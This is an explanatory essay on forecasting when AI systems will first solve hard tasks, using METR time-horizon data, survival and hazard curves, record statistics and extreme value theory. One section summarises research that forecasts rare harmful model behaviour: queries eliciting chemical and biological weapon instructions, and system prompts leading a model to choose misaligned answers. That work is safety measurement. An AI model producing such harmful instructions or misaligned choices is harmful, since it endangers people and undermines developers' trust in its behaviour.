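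In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and got a $k$ below 1 for every model, which would mean that an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. The models clustered around $k=0.6$, and humans were at about 0.37. Ord found this convincing and gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. However, METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves differ greatly on easy tasks, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's.

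A falling $k$-curve can also come from sorting, as in the table of 100 tasks. Ord had raised this in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how far the problem goes. METR's curve has the form

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is at most 1, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly this curve. More generally, if tasks differ by a frailty factor whose distribution doesn't depend on their length, a Weibull hazard with shape $k$ inside each task can produce the curve whenever $k\ge\beta$. The same bound holds for a fitted Weibull curve, so Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 implies only that the shape inside a task is at least 0.6, and the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and the fitted shape was 0.53.

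Repeated runs can separate these explanations, under further assumptions. If a task's chance of success is $e^{-ZH(t)}$, where $Z$ is its frailty, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is $e^{-2ZH(t)}$. That equals the chance of one success on an equally frail task with twice the accumulated hazard. With a Weibull hazard, such a task is $2^{1/k}$ times as long:

$$\Pr(\text{both of two runs succeed at length }t)=S\left(2^{1/k}t\right).$$

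With a constant hazard, two successes on one-hour tasks should therefore be as common as one success on two-hour tasks. If runs on the same task agree more often than that, $k$ is above 1. When Zhao applied this to METR's data, none of the main specifications gave an interval entirely within the range for a falling hazard, and some frontier models appeared to have a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the hazard appeared to rise for all five frontier models in METR's older data set and three of five in the newer one. When Zhao kept only tasks that humans had been timed on, it appeared to rise for none of ten in the newer set.

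Even this result assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao found a case where the equivalent assumption fails. The task was a chain of simple arithmetic steps, and the short version was the first half of the long one. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when asked for 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when asked for 48. A second model showed a larger drop. These were two open models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents, but data that record only whether a run succeeded usually can't reveal the problem. Given Zhao's argument, the Weibull fits are not good evidence that agents get more reliable as a task goes on.

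None of these curves contains a calendar date. As Fithian points out, the model behind METR's time horizons doesn't use release dates, and the growth over time appears only when someone plots the estimates against those dates. To predict a date, a forecaster also needs to know how long the task takes a human and to assume a trend in the horizon.

The choice of curve affects how early a first solve might come. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, the figure Ord used. Under a constant hazard, single runs reach a 5% success rate on tasks of a given length about 15 months before they reach 50%. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the gap is about 25 months. That gap is the same whether the shape comes from falling hazards or from differences between tasks.

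Extra runs help only on tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so forecasts for repeated attempts depend heavily on how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao cites Fithian's paper, which observed that all the runs agreed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if differences between tasks of the same length were ignored. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a good deal, though not all of them are all-or-nothing. Repeated runs on the target task would help a forecaster more than a better-fitting curve.

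### The precedent of mathematical conjectures

Mathematics has a much longer record of hard problems with dates. In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. One reader objected that they had used only solved problems. The table of conjectures in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) has the same limitation for forecasting, because every conjecture in it has been proved. Its waits include 3 years for the epsilon conjecture and 98 for the Poincaré conjecture.

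Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included open conjectures as well as solved ones. They had usable dates for 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been solved. A constant hazard of about 0.01 a year fitted the data adequately. This implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years, shorter than the 117 years that Bergal later estimated for AI Impacts. Three other distributions fitted about as well, so 60 solved conjectures weren't enough to determine the shape of the distribution.

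A survival forecast has to be conditional on the task still being open today. In 2012, Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They said they had allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant hazard of 0.01 a year also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and the same hazard gives only an 11% chance of its being solved in the remaining 12.

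They were more interested in the effect of measuring waiting times in calendar years. The number of conjectures posed had grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. Far more mathematical work was done in 1990 than in 1850. They concluded that the growth "essentially hides the true distribution" of waiting times.

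AI made the same problem far worse. Early results were few and hard to interpret. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia with autonomously solving four open Erdős problems in a study of 700. A figure of 13 out of 700 also circulated, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that it isn't a success rate, because it includes solutions that the system found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine results covered seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously resolved.

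The hazard then jumped on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372, or about 234, were full solutions, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. At a hazard of 0.01 a year, people would have solved about 40 of the 4,000 problems in a year, so the release contained almost six years' worth of solutions, or about ten years' worth at Bergal's rate.

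The comparison is inexact because conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia are probably harder than the average problem on OpenAI's list, and Hisano and Sornette warned that their data were probably missing many conjectures solved within a few decades. But even if the human rate for ordinary open problems were five times higher, the release would still amount to more than a year of work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that one of the most famous problems, the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was solved on 20 November by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models. The old base rate would have given it a 1% chance of being solved in any given year.

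The base rate therefore didn't hold, and a problem's age also became a weaker guide to when it would be solved. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviews open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI and gives the year of origin for 329 of them. Ninety-two date from before 2000, and 36 were posed in 2026. The older ones include the Erdős–Szemerédi sum-product conjecture for real numbers, from 1976, which a July 2026 paper disproved with the help of GPT-5.5 models. On a plot by problem age, a solve like that is 50 years away from a solve of a problem posed in 2026, although the same few models may have produced both.

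Counting releases would have explained the jump afterwards, but it wouldn't have predicted it. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 had seen 20 major models, none of which had solved a notable conjecture. Those failures would amount to only 20 observations, even with thousands of conjectures, because all the conjectures depended on the same 20 models. At 95% confidence, 20 failures are compatible with a chance of up to 14% that the next release would start solving conjectures in large numbers. A forecaster who counted each model's failure on each conjecture separately would have had tens of thousands of failures and wrongly concluded that the hazard was practically zero.

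## Record statistics and extreme value models

A survival model uses only the fact that a system failed a task, so passing 99% of FFmpeg's tests counts the same as passing 5%. Models of records and extreme values use the scores as well. They start from a hypothetical series of scores with no underlying improvement, where the odds are known, so that real improvement appears as a departure from those odds.

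### Records when nothing improves

Suppose each result is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Any of the first $n$ results is equally likely to be the best, so the $n$th is a record with probability $1/n$. The expected number of records in $n$ results is

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n,$$

counting the first result as a record. For 26 results this is about 3.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5. As Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains, these figures are the same whatever the distribution.

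Krug also shows that records in such a series are independent events, so one record doesn't make another more or less likely. If the $n$th result is a record, the chance of no further record up to result $m$ is therefore a product in which nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n+2}\cdots\frac{m-1}{m}=\frac nm.$$

A record set by the 26th result has a 50% chance of surviving to the 52nd and a 10% chance of surviving to the 260th. These chances shrink so slowly that the average wait for a new record is infinite. The median wait is still usable, and is about as many further results as came before the record.

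### The records in METR's series

*AI Doubling Rate*, a course website, reproduces the start of METR's original time horizon series. The first five systems, from GPT-2 at 2.4 seconds to GPT-4 Turbo at 8.5 minutes, each beat all earlier ones. The next three set no records, reaching between 5.4 and 6.6 minutes. If the systems were not improving, there would be a 5.7% chance of five or more records in eight results, so the five records are only weak evidence of a trend.

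The Foster–Stuart test, which *The Dual-Population Benchmark Model* (2026) generalises, also counts new lows. The eight results contain four new highs after the first and no new lows. Without improvement, there would be a 2.6% chance of new highs outnumbering new lows by four or more. Neither test accounts for the more than 200-fold growth in the best horizon.

The longer series leaves little doubt that systems are improving. Later records include Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, and Claude Mythos, the last of the 26 systems in the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed. This brings the total to at least ten. If there were no improvement, the chance of ten or more records in 26 results would be about 0.06%. METR has since revised many of the figures, but this affects the number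 of records only if it changes how the results rank. The chance of nine or more records would still be only 0.3%.

The choice of systems could inflate the count somewhat. METR skips some releases, and if the skipped ones tend to be weaker models, too many of the remaining results will be records.

It is also often unclear which system holds a record. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat GPT-5 by only 18%, which is small compared with the measurement error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in human completion times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the evidence that systems are improving is much stronger than the evidence for any particular record.

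An excess of records shows that results improved, but the dates of the records can't be used to predict the size of the next one. Squaring every horizon would leave those dates unchanged and make the jumps far larger. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it could not rule out significant breaks from the trend, such as one caused by an algorithmic breakthrough. The next record, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon 78% longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

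Equal percentage increases in time horizon aren't equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### More attempts or better ones

Records can become more frequent simply because more people try. In 1975 the statistician Mark Yang modelled Olympic records by letting the number of competitors grow while their distribution of ability stayed the same. If $N_k$ attempts take place in period $k$, every attempt so far is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that period $n$ brings a record is its share of all the attempts:

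$$P_n=\frac{N_n}{N_1+N_2+\dots+N_n}.$$

If attempts grow by a factor $\lambda$ each period, the probability that a period brings a new record tends to $1-1/\lambda$. When they double each period, half of all periods bring a record, however long the series gets.

Yang's own application to the Olympic Games predicted far too few records. Yang estimated that the pool of competitors grew by about 8% between one Games and the next, which implies a record in a given event at only 7% of Games.

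Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) found similar results in a broader test, *On the Records*, which used 171 series of records from sports, games, biology and technology. Yang's model predicts exponentially distributed waits between records, and the data clearly contradicted this in about 35% of the series. In the others, the fitted growth rates were at most 0.8%, which suggested that something besides population growth was producing the records. The 15 researchers did the study in 72 hours as an experiment in fast science, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

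Ballerini and Resnick instead let the performers improve. In their model, result $n$ is

$$X_n=Y_n+cn,$$

where the $Y_n$ are independent draws from one distribution and $c$ is the improvement per result. The record rate again tends to a constant. If the $Y_n$ follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail and scale $b$, the constant is $1-e^{-c/b}$.

The model has predicted temperature records well. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) describes a version for daily temperatures in a warming climate. If the yearly warming is 1% of the standard deviation, this version predicts 27% more heat records after 30 years than in a stable climate, and the excess is proportional to the rate of warming. At 202 European stations the rate was about 1.5%, which implies an excess of about 40%, and this matches the records observed there between 1975 and 2005. But the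 warming was steady and small compared with day-to-day variation, and neither is true of AI progress.

If results follow a Gumbel distribution, record dates can't be used to distinguish Yang's model from Ballerini and Resnick's. The best of $\lambda$ draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale $b$ has the same distribution as a single draw plus $b\ln\lambda$, so multiplying the number of attempts by $\lambda$ has the same effect as improving results by $b\ln\lambda$. For example, the expected number of records in 26 results is ten if attempts grow by 50% per release, or about 25,000-fold over the series, and it is also ten if attempts stay constant and results improve by about a third of a standard deviation per release.

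Whether new records come from extra attempts or from steady improvement matters when a task is harder than anything in the current distribution. If that distribution has an upper limit, extra attempts bring the record closer to the limit but never past it, while steady improvement eventually brings the record past any fixed difficulty. A forecaster can't tell which is producing the records from their dates alone.

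### Modelling the size of extreme results

The scores themselves contain some information about the size of the next record. The *block maxima* method divides results into blocks, such as all results in a year, and keeps the best from each. For a very broad class of distributions, the maximum of a large block approximately follows the generalised extreme value distribution:

$$G(x)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

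Here $\mu$ is the location, $\sigma$ the scale and $\xi$ the shape. If $\xi$ is negative, results have a finite upper limit at $\mu-\sigma/\xi$. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit but makes very large results exponentially rare. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavier and a very large jump is more plausible.

Keeping one result per block wastes data when a block contains several outstanding results. The *peaks over threshold* method keeps every result above a high threshold $u$ and models how far each one exceeds it. These excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

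$$\Pr(X>x\mid X>u)=\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\tilde\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is a scale that depends on the threshold. The shape $\xi$ is the same as in the block maxima model, and it largely decides how likely a big jump is.

| Shape $\xi$ | Chance of exceeding the threshold by more than $\tilde\sigma$ | By more than $3\tilde\sigma$ | By more than $4\tilde\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
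| −0.3 | 30% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 0 | 37% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 12% | 7% |

The three shapes give similar chances of a small excess, where most of the data lie, but very different chances of a large one. With $k$ results above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt k$. Even if all 26 of METR's systems counted as extremes and the true shape were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.4, so the data would be consistent with every row of the table.

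A forecaster can account for improvement by letting the location parameter rise with time, for example as $\mu(t)=\mu_0+\mu_1t$. This adds a parameter but makes the model far more realistic for AI, where the typical result from a few years ago has little relevance now.

### Forecasts of sports records

Sports researchers have much more data. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2019) uses the 200 fastest times in each of 34 events between 2001 and 2018, with at most one time per swimmer in each event. Its threshold model lets the parameters change over time and shares information between events. The model can estimate the fastest possible time in an event, the distribution of the next record and the expected wait for it.

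Other studies have looked for absolute limits. According to Wergen, Einmahl and Magnus found one in most of the athletics events they analysed in 2008. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) cites a newer analysis by Einmahl and He, which found that the men's 100 metres record is within hundredths of a second of its estimated limit and that the women's record has much more room for improvement. These estimates rely on human performance changing slowly. Wergen reports that Gembris and colleagues couldn't reject a constant level of performance in 50% to 80% of the track and field events they tested. The performance of AI systems has clearly not been constant over the same number of years.

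Fitting past records is also easier than predicting new ones. *A framework for statistical modelling of the extremes of longitudinal data* (2023) forecasts whether a swimming record held by Adam Peaty will be broken. It gives a 53% chance that a swimmer in a defined group will beat the record within 12 years, and a 24% chance that Peaty will be the first of them to do so. The 12 years aren't over, so nobody can score the full forecast yet. Swimming has plenty of data and changes slowly, but the model's probability is still close to 50% over more than a decade. An AI forecaster should probably be at least as uncertain about a single record, though the wait in AI is likely to be much shorter.

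### Where AI results strain the assumptions

The maximum score on a benchmark comes from the test rather than from the systems. An extreme value model fitted to MMLU scores would probably give a limit in the low 90s, which would be correct for the test because some of its questions are faulty. We can't infer from that limit how capable systems can become. Scores also count whole tasks, so ties are common. A benchmark of 200 tasks allows at most 201 strict records in the total score, counting a first score of zero. Records stop near the ceiling even if systems keep improving.

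A score limit is an even bigger problem for forecasting a first solve. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the best scores on FFmpeg, with an upper limit of 100%, gives zero probability to a score of exactly 100%. It could predict scores of 99% and 99.9% but never a solve. Moving the limit above 100% would remove the zero, but the forecast would then depend on an arbitrary new limit. It is better to model an unbounded ability that determines whether the system passes.

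The results are also too few and too closely related. Grouping 26 systems into blocks of five leaves only five full blocks from which to estimate at least three parameters, and blocks of five are small. Several of the 26 are successive versions from one developer, built with much of the same data and many of the same methods. Berdahl and colleagues describe a similar problem in sport, where four athletes set 48 of the 55 records in the women's pole vault, and about 14% of the top 100 finishers in major marathons had also been in the top 100 the year before. Keeping only one result per developer, as Spearing and colleagues did with one time per swimmer in each event, would reduce the dependence but leave only a handful of results.

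Measurement conditions can also change. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its scaffold for o1 and o1-preview, so even this series doesn't compare every model in exactly the same set-up.

Training methods can change more abruptly than a smooth trend allows. In swimming, full-body suits produced a jump in the number of top-200 times between 2008 and the ban at the start of 2010. Spearing and colleagues could compare those times with times from the years before and after. But once a new way of training AI models appears, nearly every later system uses it, so no unaffected group remains for comparison. A forecaster who fits a straight line through the change will underestimate progress just after it, and one who treats the jump as the new trend may badly overestimate progress.

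The full set of results helps more here than the records alone. In the New York City marathon, the course record fell by 15% in the first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. Berdahl and colleagues found that the spread of the top 100 times kept changing during those 40 years, which the record alone could not have shown. For AI, the equivalent is to keep every system's score on every task, including those that came third or tenth.

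### From a record to a particular task

If ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$ share one scale, as in item response theory, then in the simplest model a task falls at the first release $n$ for which

$$\max(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)>b.$$

Only a system that sets a record in ability can then be the first to solve the task. But many record-setting systems won't solve it, because their ability may still be below $b$.

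The total score is a less direct guide, because it doesn't show which tasks a system solved. A first solve can also come without a record total. If one system has resolved 40 ProgramBench tasks and a later one resolves 37, FFmpeg could be among the 37 but not the 40. This is plausible whenever systems have different strengths, as GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent did on FrontierMath. Repeated runs make the total even less reliable as a guide, because a system whose ability is somewhat below $b$ may still succeed once in a hundred attempts.

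To turn an extreme value model into a forecast for one task, we calculate the chance that the best ability in each future block exceeds $b$. With a Gumbel distribution and a location $\mu(t)$, the chance in block $t$ is

$$h_t=1-\exp\left[-e^{-(b-\mu(t))/\sigma}\right].$$

Suppose that each block lasts six months and $b$ is three scale units above the first block's location parameter. The table gives the chance that the task is still unsolved after each block.

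| Block | Location stays fixed | Location rises by $\sigma$ per block | Location rises by $1.9\sigma$ per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| 3 | 86% | 58% | 7% |
| 4 | 82% | 21% | nearly 0 |

If the location is fixed, the median solve time falls in the 14th block, almost seven years away. If the location rises by $\sigma$ per block, the median falls in the fourth block, and if it rises by $1.9\sigma$ per block, in the third. The trend therefore matters more than the exact shape of the tail, unless the task is so hard that solving it soon would take an exceptional jump.

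Acceleration of this size may already have happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on AECI, a benchmark measure, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. A forecaster should still give some weight to a faster trend than a constant $\mu_1$ fitted to the whole series implies.

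### Forecasting rare behaviour in a fixed model

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied extreme value theory to AI in a setting that suits the theory better. The goal was to predict from a small test whether a model would do something harmful over many more queries. For instance, 100 attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas might all fail, while one of the next 10,000 succeeds.

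Their method starts with each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. This can be measured, or estimated from repeated sampling, even when a single answer would almost certainly be harmless. They convert it to a score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is roughly a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest cover roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the line then gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, which a deployment of 100,000 queries would be expected to reach.

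For the misuse tests, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the predictions with the actual values. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Measure | Extreme value method | Normal-distribution baseline |
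|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest probability, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the chance of any harmful output, in powers of ten, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. A minority of very bad misses must account for much of it, because 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. When Jones and colleagues predicted 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

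They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. The method's average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In a smaller test that estimated probabilities by sampling whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

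These are good results for forecasts that extend up to a thousand times beyond the data, and the extreme value method beat the baseline on nearly every measure. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they point out that real attackers may adapt. Each fit also uses only ten scores, so a forecast can change a lot depending on the test set.

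The model stays fixed throughout, which is the main difference from forecasting a first solve over several years. Each new query is another draw from the same distribution, so extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 100,000 means predicting what the same model would do with more chances, and the researchers can generate all 100,000 to check their forecast. A first-solve forecast has only a few dozen AI systems to work from, each drawn from a different distribution. The result of the 27th system depends on what developers invent, so the tail of the results from the first 26 may not predict it.

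The method could still help with forecasts about today's models. A forecaster could write many prompts for the same hard task, estimate the chance of success with each, and use those estimates to predict whether the best of 10,000 prompts would work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes such forecasts with a way of estimating each query's risk that takes less compute. This may be affordable for a short question, but for a long agentic task at $300 a run, 100 prompts with 100 runs each would cost $3 million. If every run failed, the forecaster would have no scores to fit a line to.

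## Dating a solve from task difficulty and the trend in AI ability

Improvement from one model to the next usually determines when a hard task is first solved, and a test of one fixed model doesn't measure it. METR's time horizons express this improvement in hours of human work. If a task would take a person 200 hours, and the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate when that length will reach 200 hours.

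### From human working times to a doubling time

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and times them. They get the same instructions as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes at 4 and 9 hours give a length of 6 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the first version of this method, which used more than 800 timed attempts at 170 tasks. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes about 3 seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run up to 30 times faster.

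Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark was roughly what a skilled human had achieved. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, with $h$ at 2 hours and $\beta$ at 0.86, the agent should succeed in 77% of runs on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

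The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The slope of the line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

That interval is much tighter than the interval for any single horizon. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are highly correlated between models. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every system's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the line barely changes.

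Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter.

| Date | Basis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original suite, systems from 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, recent systems | about 4 months |
| 20 November 2026 | New suite with much longer tasks | about 3.6 months |

The middle figure is for the plot that METR replaced in November and comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest figure is secondhand, since Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) takes it from The Information's coverage of the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

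The three figures cover different periods and different tasks, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable measure of acceleration. The first paper already showed a faster recent trend, with a doubling time of 143 days (4.7 months) for systems released in 2024 alone. Some of the change also comes from the measurement scale. Costa's comparison of the two earlier suite versions implies that one doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months without any change in the AI systems.

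### A date for a 200-hour task

If the horizon is $h$ hours today and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a task of $L$ hours after

$$D\log_2\frac{L}{h}\ \text{months}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to METR. A 200-hour task is 4.06 doublings beyond that. The newest reported horizon, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the task is 2.32 doublings away, counting from September 2026, when the model was already in use.

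| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 4.06 | April 2027 (14.6 months) | June 2028 (28 months) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 2.32 | May 2027 (8.4 months) | January 2028 (16 months) |

The two dates at the faster rate nearly agree, as they should if the trend held. Going from 12 to 40 hours in seven months is a doubling every four months, though the two horizons come from different suites and aren't strictly comparable. At the slower rate, the date moved five months earlier because systems improved faster than doubling every seven months. So spring 2027 is the better central estimate for when the curve reaches 50% at 200 hours, with a tail into 2028 in case progress slows.

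### How much earlier a 5% success rate arrives

A first solve doesn't need a 50% success rate. Rearranging the logistic curve gives the length of task at which an agent succeeds with probability $p$:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This implies a $\beta$ between about 0.77 and 1, from which the 5% horizon can be calculated.

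| 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 5% horizon is longer by a factor of | Lead of the 5% date, 3.6-month doubling | Lead, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 5 | 30 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 6 | 45 | 20 months | 38 months |

With the middle value, the curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 8% success rate on 200-hour tasks in February 2026, 14 months before the 50% date. How this rate applies to a particular task depends on how much tasks of the same length differ.

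If all 200-hour tasks are equally hard and runs are independent, 20 runs by Opus 4.6 would have had an 82% chance of at least one success, and the first solve would probably have come as soon as someone paid for the runs. If instead a system either always solves a given task or never does, extra runs don't help, and the 8% is the chance that this task is among the few that Opus 4.6 can do. The chance that some system has solved it then reaches 50% in April 2027 and 80% in January 2028.

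Real tasks fall between these cases, as GPT-5's runs on tasks near its horizon showed. So a first solve well before April 2027 is quite plausible for a typical 200-hour task, but a forecaster can't simply move the median to the 5% date. The 5% date is a more reasonable median for a benchmark of a dozen such tasks, since only one of them has to be easy for AI.

The 8% also depends on a part of the curve that no data supports. If horizons double every seven months, the 5% date comes 15 months before the 50% date under the constant hazard that Ord first proposed, and 35 months before it under the logistic curve.

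An experiment by METR shows how fragile this tail is. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks, which flattens its fitted logistic curve. When METR counted every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Extending the curves to 200 hours (five weeks of work) gives a predicted success rate of about 16% before the change and about 5% after it. Failures on tasks of a few minutes shouldn't triple the estimated chance of completing a task that long. Fitting one slope to all systems is safer, and METR found that it also predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did.

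### The ceiling and the human times

METR acknowledged in February 2026 that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. No task in version 1.1 was longer than 30 hours, and a 200-hour task is 2.7 doublings beyond the longest. METR gave its 16-hour warning in May 2026 with its results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but the problem was visible before then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which revises a forecast from January 2026, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

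A few tasks can also shift the result. *How to game the METR plot* complains that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025". METR's own checks on Opus 4.6 partly support this. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers the model's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model does very well on a handful of public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. METR thought the successes looked legitimate and suspects that the drop mostly reflects noise in the estimate.

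The human times are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks are the most likely to lack a measured time, since fewer people attempt and finish them. METR estimates that 80% of these expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because some tasks rank among the longest only because of error. Correcting for this might shorten the leading systems' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

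The November re-analysis by ErnestScribbler, by contrast, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR estimates task lengths by averaging only the successful attempts, and the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. Including their attempts increases the estimated task lengths, and therefore the horizons.

Because the trend is exponential, even large errors in a horizon move the date by only a few months. The table shows how such errors change the April 2027 date, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

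| Change | Effect on the 12-hour horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of the 95% interval | 66 hours or 5.3 hours | 9 months earlier or 4 months later |
| Correction for noisy human times | about 30% shorter | 2 months later |
| Failed human attempts counted | 28% to 47% longer | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter | 3 months later |
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% shorter | up to 2 months later |

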